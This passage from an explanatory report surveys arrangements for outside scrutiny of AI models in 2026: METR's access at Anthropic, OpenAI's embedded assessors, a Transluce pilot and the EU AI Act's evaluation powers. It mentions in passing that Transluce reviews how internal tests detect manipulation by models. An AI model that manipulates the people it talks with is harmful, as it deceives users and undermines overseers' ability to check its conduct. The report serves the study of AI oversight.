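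Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". According to Dmytro Sizov (2026) of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the team had six researchers, and Anthropic could not veto their reports but could require them to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data. An auditor of persuasion working under similar terms might be able to publish averages but not the conversations behind them. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a British parliamentary committee that redactions in a METR report on another subject made METR's work hard for others to verify.

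In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", which leaves out the public's conversations with them. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the access was much narrower than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

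Transluce's work was the closest to an audit of persuasion. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as manipulation. Transluce's staff can read many transcripts from training and evaluation runs. They could learn a lot from these about how a model tries to influence people, but not whether any real person remembered or believed what it wrote.

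The European Commission had the broadest legal powers. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check compliance when other information is insufficient or to investigate risks on a European scale. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand as much access to a model as the provider's employees have. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks including harmful manipulation, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

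These evaluation powers apply to general-purpose models, not to each campaign's chatbot. The regulation's examples of access include source code, model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, but not users' conversations, so it is unclear whether the Commission could use this power to obtain those conversations or to quiz users. It would also have to choose its cases carefully, because its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).
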